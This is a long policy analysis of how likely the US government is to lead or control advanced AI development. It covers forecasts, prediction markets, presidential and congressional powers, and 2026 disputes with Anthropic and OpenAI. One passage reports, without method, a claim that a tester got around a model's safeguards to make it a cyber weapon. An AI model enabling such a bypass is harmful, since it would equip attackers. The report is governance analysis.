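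Cost used to be a strong reason to expect state control, but it has weakened. The Manhattan Project cost nearly $2 billion, about 0.3% of American output in 1943–45. The same share of today's economy would be around $90 billion a year, while the Stargate data-centre plan alone averages $125 billion a year. No company was trying to build an atomic bomb in 1942, so there would have been no bomb without the government. Several companies are now trying to build advanced AI and will carry on if the government does nothing, so to take control, officials would have to interrupt existing work instead of starting it. The history of the laser suggests that a company may also finish first while secrecy hampers the team the government is paying.

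### A workshop with eleven forecasters

Base rates leave out what people know about the present, so Anderson-Samways and Delaney also asked eleven people for estimates in a three-hour online workshop. Six were professional forecasters, and five were experts on US AI policy whose experience included the Pentagon, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two large AI companies. All eleven made estimates, read one another's reasons, saw the historical data, discussed their disagreements and then revised their estimates.

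The forecast was about AIR-10, a system that would make leading teams ten times faster at research on AI algorithms and designs. In principle, a test could give some teams ten weeks without any post-2022 AI and others one week with the new system. The system would qualify if judges who didn't know which teams had used it found the results equally good. This standard is narrower than matching top experts at nearly all intellectual work, but it covers the ability most likely to start an intelligence explosion.

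A project counted as government-led only if officials both decided when to start or stop developing the model and acquired the finished model to use as they saw fit. A president's power to halt a company's training run would not be enough by itself, and neither would a law entitling the government to a copy of a model it had no part in developing. The participants also had to assume that AIR-10 would first appear in the United States, by the end of 2035.

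Their average estimate was 34%. The six forecasters averaged 28% and the five policy experts averaged 40%. Each participant also gave a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the answer an ideal forecaster would give with all the available information. On average, these ranges ran from 11% to 61%.

The participants then divided the total among five kinds of project:

| Type of government-led project | Probability |
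|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more laboratories | 14% |
| One private contractor working voluntarily | 9% |
| One government laboratory from start to finish | 4% |
| Nationalisation partway through the project | 4% |
| One private company under legal compulsion | 3% |
| Total | 34% |

Every government-led project belongs to exactly one type, so the figures for the types add up to the total chance that the government leads, 34%. The remaining 66% covers cases where it doesn't. The 34% isn't comparable with the forecasters' 28%, because the figures for the types are averages over all eleven participants. The types added up exactly to the overall estimate for seven participants, differed from it by one point for three, and differed by eight points for one.

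Consortia and voluntary contracts make up about two-thirds of the total, or 23 points. Four participants thought officials would not want to pick a winner among several strong companies, which makes a consortium attractive. Four also pointed out that government laboratories are far behind in computing power and especially in talent. Nationalisation, defined narrowly as the government moving an unfinished project into its own laboratory, got only 4%. Two participants thought a seizure was more likely after the training run, once officials had seen impressive results. That would not count here, although it could well give the government control.

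The participants also estimated a 46% chance that the armed forces or an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian department, would run a government-led project. Multiplying this by the 34% chance of a government-led project gives about a 16% chance of a military-led AIR-10.

The 34% is the most careful estimate available of the chance of a government-led project, but it comes from eleven people and predates the events of 2026. The final debate hardly changed their minds. The historical data had more effect, and eight of them said it had raised their estimates. They still stayed well below the 59% that a simple statistical model gave when it treated all five reference classes as equally informative, evidently because they thought today's private AI industry makes the older cases a poor guide.

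### What the prediction platforms are asking

Unlike a workshop, prediction platforms can update their figures continually. Metaculus pools its users' forecasts, Manifold lets people bet with play money, and Kalshi is an exchange where people trade with real money. Their figures are for different events, which is why they seem to contradict one another.

| Platform | Event | Probability | Date of figure |
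|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | The group that develops the first AGI is part of a government project | 11% | 26 October 2026 |
| Metaculus | That group is part of a for-profit corporation | 87% | 26 October 2026 |
| Metaculus | The US government controls any US AI company or project before 2029 | 23% | 4 June 2026 |
| Kalshi | The US government takes operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030 | 40% | Spring 2026 |
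| Manifold | The US government takes control of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030 | 21% | 1 February 2026 |
| Manifold | The same for Anthropic | 23% | 19 April 2026 |

The Metaculus forecast of 11% and the workshop's 34% differ less than they appear to. Metaculus users are forecasting who develops the system, and a company that builds it under a government contract might count as a for-profit corporation. In the workshop, only 8 of the 34 percentage points involved a government laboratory completing the system, either from the start or after nationalisation. That is close to the 11% on Metaculus, though the match may be partly luck, since the Metaculus event includes other governments and has no deadline.

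A government could take over a minor AI company in 2027 and have no say over the first advanced system, or it could take over the leading company a month after that system appeared. Either takeover would resolve the Kalshi contract as a yes but would not be a government-led project in the workshop's sense.

Different deadlines explain some of the gap between Metaculus and Kalshi. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) stood at 20% in November 2025 and rose to 23% by June 2026. If the risk is the same every month, a 23% chance by the end of 2028 becomes about 30% by the end of 2029. The remaining ten points would come from differences in the wording and in who is betting. PredictMarketCap (2026) recorded a Kalshi price of 37% on 18 March. A month later, Octagon AI recorded that the price fell nine points and fully recovered two days afterwards, with no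 known cause. Only 419 contracts had been traded in the market's history. With so little trading, the price could be ten points off without anyone correcting it.

A question about one company should also get a lower figure than a question about any company. If takeovers of OpenAI and Anthropic were independent, with chances of 21% and 23%, the chance of at least one would be 39%, almost the Kalshi price. The actual chance of at least one should be lower, because a crisis that led to one takeover could easily lead to the other. Including Google, Meta and the remaining companies would raise the figure somewhat.

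Manifold defines "control" more broadly than ordinary speech does. Its question *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* would resolve to yes if the National Security Agency secretly copied OpenAI's models, even if the company kept making all its own decisions. A forced shutdown or steady, successful pressure on the chief executive would also count, but a normal government contract would not. Manifold's *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies* has the same rules. Because copying and shutdowns count, these figures are too high as estimates of lasting control over a working system.

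The OpenAI figure jumped 15 points when Aschenbrenner published his essay in June 2024. It was still at 37% on Manifold that November, but had fallen to 21% by February 2026. Some of that drop was expected as the deadline approached, but the rest suggests that bettors found the essay less convincing as they watched what the government did.

The highest probabilities are for milder forms of government involvement and come from very few people. Manifold's *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"* gave a 75% chance by 2030 as of December 2025, but a single $10 billion government investment in AI by either country would be enough, and only six people had traded. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030* (2024) also gave 75%, for the "soft nationalization" of at least one frontier company, based on three forecasters. Manifold's *Will the US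 government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027* gave 14% in April 2026, with four traders. With so few participants, these estimates are little better than casual opinion.

### If the system arrives in 2027

Most of these forecasts date from before 10 November 2026, when the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its timelines. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, starts from an estimate by METR, which measures AI abilities. METR thinks that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as the historical rate and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

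All the forecasters in the group now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human team working without AI. Previously, the most bullish forecaster in the group gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

Such a short timeline makes a government-built system much less likely. Groves needed almost three years, and he started with a large budget and wartime powers. Four of the eleven workshop participants had already given the government's slowness as a reason for doubt. On Metaculus, the median date for the launch of a Manhattan-style project to build AGI is February 2028. If that date and the AI Futures forecast are both right, a company will already have the system when the government launches its project. Officials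 also may not become alarmed by a speed-up in research in time to act.

Short timelines also favour government control in some ways. Developers would have little time to find cheaper training methods, so the first system would probably depend on a few huge data centres within the state's reach. The companies already have the staff and equipment, so a government could gain control through a contract or a legal order much sooner than it could set up a new laboratory. And if officials come to believe that a decisive technology is months away, they may accept measures that they would reject in calmer times. Five workshop participants thought legal compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced abilities.

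These pressures could cancel out, so the overall odds need not change much even if the timeline changes a lot. As a rough illustration using guessed adjustments, suppose a 2027 arrival rules out a government laboratory and halves the chance of a consortium, which takes time to organise. The workshop's 34% then falls to 23%. If alarm in Washington also doubles the combined chance of a contract or legal compulsion, from 12% to 24%, the total rises to 35%, close to the original figure. But that total depends much more on a single company and on a government alarmed enough to act.

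The workshop left out the events that short timelines may affect most. A government that misses the training run can still take over the finished system, and short timelines make this more likely. November's update is therefore a reason to lower the odds of government-led development, but a weaker reason to lower the odds of government control if that includes a seizure in the months after development.

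The early date is far from certain. In October the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was November 2030, with a range from 2028 to 2036. This date is later partly because Metaculus uses a more demanding definition, which also requires the system to be able to direct a robot in assembling a model car. If the later date is closer to the truth, the government has about four years and a presidential election before the system arrives, and a state-led consortium becomes practical again.

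## Could a government build the system itself or take over a company?

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a government "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), and all 12 commissioners voted for the report.

The commission's plan would give the executive branch the money and authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It would also give the industry's supplies a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority ratings in American defence procurement. A supplier has to fill DX orders before its other orders. Neither measure requires a government laboratory, so the plan is less like Los Alamos than its name suggests. Companies would still train the models, and officials would control the resulting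 system only if the contracts let them decide the aims of the research and how the system is used. The recommendation does not specify those terms, and Congress has not set up the programme.

### What a national project would need

For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025), of the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year working out how a national superintelligence project could succeed or fail. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces veterans, intelligence officers and AI researchers. Perrigo points out in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that they argue neither for nor against such a project.

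Their main worry is security. They toured a large AI data centre with former special forces operators, who described an attack costing perhaps $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion site for six months or more. Fixing that weakness would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, but others are harder to remove. Many electrical components come only from China. One Taiwanese company makes about 70% of the small controllers that monitor servers, and these keep running even when the server is off. Several teams have studied whether existing data centres could be upgraded to withstand a top intelligence service, and have tentatively concluded that they could not. A secure project would therefore need a new data centre, and in April 2025 the brothers thought work on it might have to start within months.

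Outsiders can't check much of this, because the sources are anonymous and the public version has long redactions. OpenAI told *TIME* that the claims about its own security seemed outdated. But if the brothers are roughly right about construction, a government that wants a system in 2027 will have to use the companies' existing buildings, with their weaknesses.

Oversight would also slow a project down, as Harris and Harris admit. They take the nuclear chain of command as a model, with several people signing off on major decisions. They want overseers to talk directly to the researchers instead of relying on managers, and they would forbid anyone to consult a highly persuasive AI alone. They think the project has to put these checks in place before it needs them.

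The brothers expect that if one department ran the project, it would be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers and nuclear secrets. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they asked, including some inside the government, doubted that officials could run it well from day to day. The brothers would limit the department to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, AI control and the chain of command. So even a "national project" might leave most technical decisions to companies, which would put it somewhere between permission and direction on the four-step scale.

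In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a state project would defeat its own purpose. If superintelligence would be as decisive in war as supporters of a project assume, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the system was ready. Secrecy wouldn't help, since everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that the project's energy use would reveal it. Harris and Harris reply that a private company close to superintelligence would provoke the same reaction. That seems mostly right, although an official announcement would remove any doubt a rival still had about American intentions. The objection makes a government project less likely only if it convinces officials, who may be more willing to risk sabotage than to let a rival build superintelligence first.

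### What the Genesis Mission is for

The Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy leads, is the nearest thing to a national AI project. Trump's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) directs the department to connect federal datasets, supercomputers and robotic laboratories in one platform, and to train "scientific foundation models" that specialise in fields such as biology or materials. The mission's goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

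In July 2026 the government committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The mission's tasks range from childhood cancer and the electricity grid to the design of nuclear weapon components, but they do not include building a general AI system. By October its first-year total had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

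The Genesis Mission depends on companies for general-purpose AI. Its consortium includes all 17 of the Department of Energy's national laboratories and 41 companies, nonprofits and foundations, whose contributions include computing time and access to models (Department of Energy, 2026). In October, 11 partners pledged $2.4 billion, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Donated credits let government scientists use OpenAI's models but give them no say in how the company trains future ones.

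The mission could still make a later project easier. It gives the department practice in training models, and the order requires standard agreements with companies on intellectual property and the vetting of users. A government in a hurry could reuse these.

### Money, chips and people

Private spending on data centres now dwarfs federal spending on research.

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | $720–740 billion |
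| US defence budget, fiscal year 2026 | About $1 trillion |
| Federal research and development in all fields, per year | About $200 billion |
| Federal commitments to the Genesis Mission, July 2026 | Over $5 billion |

Fitzgerald (2026) calculated the company total in *Follow the CAPEX* by adding up the four firms' own guidance. It is nearly three times what it was two years earlier, according to Chang (2026) in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. At that rate, the four companies spend $5 billion in two and a half days. Some of the money goes to ordinary cloud computing and, at Amazon, to warehouses. But even if only half of the total were for AI, that half would still be well above the whole federal research budget.

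Harris and Harris calculated that the $300 billion expected for 2025 was almost 20% of federal discretionary spending, the part that Congress sets each year. On the same basis, the figure for 2026 is more than 40%. They doubt that Congress would pay that much without a terrifying demonstration of AI, which they think would come too late. They would let private investors keep funding the research in return for profits from any models that are safe to sell. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

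This comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because a government project would not have to match the whole industry. For example, it would not have to serve hundreds of millions of customers. Congress could afford a budget of $100 billion a year if it wanted to. That would be a tenth of defence spending and about the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project took.

Chips are a tighter limit. The Department of Energy (2026) lists a planned supercomputer called Solstice, a partnership with Oracle and Nvidia. Nvidia announced in 2025 that Solstice would have 100,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. In principle, that is enough to repeat the largest known training run in under 100 days. But OpenAI already had about seven times as much computing power at the end of 2025. The final training run uses only a minority of the computing power that research needs, and scientists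 in other fields will also want to use Solstice.

The companies also employ the people who know how to use such machines. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000 a year, while Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers more than $100 million in 2025. The contractors that run nearly all the national laboratories can pay more than the government, but nowhere near that much. A government could avoid this problem by hiring a whole company under contract, as the United States did for the atomic bomb, but then it would no longer be building the system itself.

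### Powers the president already has

If companies have the chips and the staff, taking control of a company is quicker for a government than building the system itself. The US government has several legal tools for doing this, most of which fall well short of ownership.

The strongest legal power for everyday use is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the US president require a company to accept a contract that he considers necessary for national defence and to fill it ahead of other work. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities, which could give a government project first claim on Nvidia's chips or Microsoft's data centres. The act also gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they cooperate under a government-sponsored agreement, so rival developers could pool their work.

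It is less clear that the president could use the act to obtain a model's weights. Under the regulations, a supplier may refuse an order for something it does not supply. A developer that sells only access to its best model could argue that it does not supply the weights or a version retrained to the army's requirements. Officials threatened to use the act against Anthropic in early 2026 but did not test this argument. The act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Most of the act's other provisions also expire unless Congress keeps renewing them.

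A 1977 law on emergency economic powers lets the president declare an emergency over a threat from abroad, but he can then block only dealings in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. He could cut an AI company off from foreign investors and customers, which might hurt it badly, as export controls hurt Anthropic in June 2026. He can't use the law to confiscate an American company from its American owners, because it allows confiscation only of certain foreign property, after an attack or during armed hostilities.

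Secrecy orders are weaker still. When someone applies for a patent, defence agencies can ask the patent office to withhold it and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An inventor who disobeys can go to prison, and one who suffers a loss can claim compensation. But AI companies mostly keep their weights and training methods secret instead of patenting them, so there is usually no application for the agencies to act on. Even under a secrecy order, a company still owns its invention.

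One Cold War law lets the president take possession of a plant and run it, with fair compensation, if the manufacturer refuses a priority order. The order must be for articles that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. This would cover a missile factory, but probably not a data centre running a model that also has civilian uses, unless Congress first paid for a military version.

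The government can also buy a company by agreement or take it by force of law. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the state takes private property, which usually means market value. The president also needs Congress to authorise the taking and provide the money. After the 2008 financial crisis, the government acquired, by agreement, almost 80% of the insurer AIG and about 60% of General Motors. Both companies needed a rescue, so their shareholders could hardly refuse. An AI developer that can easily raise money from investors could hold out for a much better price.

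### The steel mills and the atom

The main legal barrier to a sudden seizure is a Supreme Court ruling from the Korean War. In April 1952, with a strike about to halt steel production, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No statute authorised the seizure, and the majority held that neither the emergency nor his role as commander in chief could take the place of one. Congress had considered such a power for labour disputes in 1947 and rejected it, which counted against him.

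The ruling bars a president from seizing private companies on his own authority. It doesn't stop Congress from authorising a seizure or a company from agreeing to cooperate.

The ruling also came almost eight weeks after the seizure. A trial judge had decided against Truman within three weeks, but an appeals court let the government keep the mills during the appeal. The delay did the steel companies little lasting harm, because their own presidents kept running the mills and got them back intact. In eight weeks, officials in an AI company's offices could copy the weights, question the staff and learn how the system works. A court could order them to leave and delete their copy, but they would still know what they had learned. If AI progress were very fast, a seizure that the courts later struck down might still determine who led in AI.

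Congress has far more power than the president here, and it used that power to take control of nuclear technology. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima. The act gave a new civilian commission ownership of all fissile material in the country and of almost every plant that could produce it. It also barred patents on nuclear weapons. Information about making weapons or fissile material was secret by default, even if a private scientist had worked it out alone. Congress did not allow privately owned reactors until 1954.

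Congress could write a similar law for AI, for example by making the state the owner of any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. But in 1946 the government already owned the bomb plants and had paid for nearly all the research, so there were hardly any private owners to compensate and no customers to upset. A state monopoly on AI would affect many owners and customers, and the companies' investors would lobby against the bill. Taking the companies' models before an obvious catastrophe would be much bolder than passing the 1946 act after Hiroshima.

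### The price of half a company

Anthropic, for example, had a market value of about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026. Half the shares at that price would cost $875 billion, or ten and a half months of the defence budget. Buyers of whole companies usually pay more than the market price. With a 30% premium, half of Anthropic would cost about $1.14 trillion, more than a full year's defence budget.

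Officials could not easily reduce the compensation they owed by talking down the share price, because courts generally ignore changes in value that the taking itself causes. Buying half the shares may not give the government half the votes, since some companies, such as Google and Meta, have given their founders shares with ten votes each. The government would also control only one company, while several are within a few months of each other in AI development.

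The government could get money back by selling its shares later, as it did with General Motors, but a contract still looks much cheaper. Replacing all of Anthropic's revenue, about $81 billion a year, in return for exclusive use of its models would cost less each year than a tenth of the price of half the shares. Investors who expect rapid growth would want more, but the government could pay double for five years and still spend less than it would on the shares. A government that wants to decide what the company builds therefore has little financial reason to own it.

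### Stakes, consortia and open investment

In June 2026, Trump suggested a cheaper kind of ownership, saying the government might take stakes in leading AI companies. He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI would donate its shares to a "Public Wealth Fund", an idea Altman had first pitched to the administration in early 2025. Anthropic was not in talks about a stake, which suggests companies could still decline.

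A donated stake of a few percent would give the government no more control than its stake in Intel does. It could also weaken regulation, because the government would lose money whenever it delayed a profitable model. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the state to hold 50% of each of the three companies. If those shares carried ordinary votes, his plan would reach the ownership step. Congress would have to pass it, though, and the companies would surely challenge it in court.

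In a government-led consortium, several developers would work on one system under common direction. Participants in the 2025 forecasting workshop considered this the most likely form of government-led project. Harris and Harris suggest that if the laboratories merged, their investors could divide future revenue according to each company's market value at the time of the merger. The government would then not have to buy the companies, but the companies would have to agree, and the leading company would have little reason to share its work with the others.

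Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) favours a consortium of democratic countries with fixed, weighted votes and an agreement to renegotiate after some years. The member governments would control the system jointly, but the United States might hold less than half of the votes.

Bostrom wrote in 2014 about states nationalising AI projects, and has since proposed a way to make that harder. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes one or more companies whose shares people and governments worldwide can buy, perhaps with a 20% limit for any one country. Rich and powerful shareholders, at home and abroad, would have a personal reason to defend the leading company against seizure. Bostrom also hopes that rivals who own part of that company will feel less need to race against it.

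The host government would keep the power to block unsafe products, vet technical staff and halt work on more capable models until they met its standards. It would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. This is a strong form of the permission step. The government could stop the company's research as well as its releases, though it could not tell the company what to build.

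The promise may not hold, because a later Congress can repeal a law and a frightened president may ignore an informal pledge. Physical safeguards can hardly protect a company from both its own government and foreign spies. Bostrom suggests spreading data centres across several countries, so that no government could seize them all. Harris and Harris want almost the opposite, a guarded site deep inside the United States, because intelligence specialists told them that links between distant sites would be too easy to attack.

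| Route | Step on the scale | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | Ownership or operation | Congress |
| Contracts of the kind the USCC proposed | Direction, if they set research aims | Congress and the companies |
| Defense Production Act orders | Part of direction, mainly over chips and services | The president |
| Purchase of most of the votes | Ownership | Congress, and the shareholders unless it compels them |
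| Small donated stake | None, unless it carries a veto | The company |
| Government-led consortium | Direction | The companies, and Congress if it costs much |
| Bostrom's open company | Permission | Congress, to make the promises binding |

The options that give the state the most control need an act of Congress, while the president can issue a priority order in a day. Forethought expects that if a private company reaches AGI first, its government will step in anyway, hastily and without allies. A government in a hurry would have to start with orders, contracts and pressure. It would probably gain some power to direct the company long before it owned any of it, and might then no longer need ownership.

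## How far does the US government already direct private AI companies?

In 2026 the US government used orders, contracts and pressure to influence the country's leading AI companies, and Anthropic faced all three. By the autumn, officials could in practice delay the release of a powerful American model and help choose its first users, although no law required companies to consult them. They still had no say over what the companies trained.

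### Rules that asked only for information

In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to share their safety-test results with the government and disclose large computing clusters. The order did not take any decisions away from the companies. The Cairo Review argues that it normalized exceptional state oversight of such models and clusters.

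Trump repealed the order in January 2025, and companies went back to sharing what they chose, mainly through voluntary tests with the Commerce Department. In May 2025 the department announced it would scrap a Biden rule that put model weights on the list of controlled exports. That left officials with a weaker legal basis when they wanted to control an AI model a year later.

### The Pentagon and the two forbidden uses

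American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. By January 2026, their terms of use allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon at first saw no security risk in these limits. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

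That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would either label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the label implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use, while using the Act implies that it is too valuable to do without.

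Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even non-military business. Hegseth signed the formal label on 3 March but never used the Defense Production Act.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which ruled in opposite ways. One law, from 2010, concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a military system. On 27 August Judge Lin in California ruled that Anthropic did not fit that description and that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticising official views on military AI. She noted that the day after Hegseth signed the label, a Pentagon official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

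The other law, from 2018, is broader and covers "any person" who might manipulate a product so that it stops working. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under this law by two to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that Anthropic's good intentions made no difference. Judge Henderson dissented (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*). She thought the law was aimed at deceptive sabotage, not at a supplier who openly states its restrictions. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

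On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

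The judges also disagreed about how much power a developer keeps over a model after delivering it. Judge Lin found that Anthropic can't see, change or switch off Claude once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Judge Katsas, who wrote for the majority in Washington, answered that Anthropic shapes every new version in training and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions indefinitely. He has a point, because a military that needs a steady supply of better models depends on the people who train them, and tests might miss something a developer had hidden. That gives a government reason to want a say in training as well as in use, but the Pentagon responded by dropping Anthropic, which gave it no say in either.

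The threat seems to have worked better on other companies. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and would never give any of them a veto over it, and OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems within about a day of Anthropic's punishment. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defends the Pentagon. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

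The government continued to deal with Anthropic. In April Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials, and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began to deploy it. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic has engineers working inside the NSA on hacking operations against China.

### The June order

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, with its voluntary 30-day previews, was much gentler. It lets companies and officials choose together which trusted partners get a model next. The head of the NSA decides which models qualify, and the secret benchmark measures their hacking ability. Under a clause the White House added, nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

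The clause limits only what officials can do under that part of the order. The Commerce Department has separate powers under export law, and it used them ten days later.

### The export letter of 12 June

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for the general public with more safeguards. The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company can't reliably determine its users' nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

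The two sides disagreed about the reason. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could turn the model into a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, mentions two other proposed explanations. One is that Anthropic gave a South Korean telecoms company a powerful version without White House permission, and the other is that the administration was continuing its quarrel with Anthropic.

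Anthropic got both models back on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

### Is answering a question an export?

The Commerce Department usually controls exports through published rules, which take time because it has to invite comments first. It can avoid the delay by sending a single company a private letter "informing" it that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* therefore says the method is not new, but calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented.

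The letter covered sending the models abroad and "releasing" them to foreigners. The law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. But someone who uses Fable only types a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The letter's legality depends largely on whether that exchange releases the model's technology.

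Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt it. In 2016 the Commerce Department itself said that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The department has also treated cloud computing, which works in much the same way, as a service outside these rules. And the letter cited a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to all foreigners and named no military-intelligence use.

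The government's best reply is probably that some of the technology can leak out through distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has often warned about this. However, a determined engineer can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the rules on deemed exports still exempt finished programs.

Rozenshtein also suggests that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain the information needed to build, say, hacking tools. That would justify a ban on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on the whole model. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that current law doesn't already cover it. Even so, he finds the letter easier to defend than the supply-chain label. The law applies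 most clearly to the weights themselves, but a control on those would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the people who could fix the problem.

Anthropic still obeyed the letter at once. A legal-technology company sued on 23 June, and Anthropic got its models back eight days later. A government that needs only a few weeks of obedience may not need a strong legal case, as with Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

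### GPT-5.6 and the approved partners

OpenAI had planned an open release of its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI what Axios described as a green light for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

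Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their software, and OpenAI ran a similar programme. On 17 July, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that both companies now needed government approval for the organisations they chose. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the White House called participation voluntary.

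### A framework that few people have read

The June order also required a written framework for these voluntary reviews. The framework was complete by early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials would not reveal its contents or say who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

On 4 August people from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to read a regulatory framework for AI models. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that the framework covers only closed models. Trump's advisers told the companies that models with downloadable weights would not be tested for now. The White House had not put one official in charge, so the national cyber director,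 treasury secretary and commerce secretary shared the work. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought a company could not really refuse to cooperate once the White House decided its model was a security risk.

The framework's text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that outsiders still didn't know, such as which models the framework covers and whether a company may share a model with a foreign government. The text was still unpublished in November.

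### Release, but not training

On the four-step scale from visibility to ownership, most of these measures belong to the first two steps.

| Date | Measure | Step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to January 2025 | Compulsory reports on powerful models | Visibility |
| February–March 2026 | Demand that Anthropic allow all lawful uses | An attempt at direction, which failed |
| 2 June | Voluntary access before release | Visibility |
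| 12 June to 1 July | Export licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Permission |
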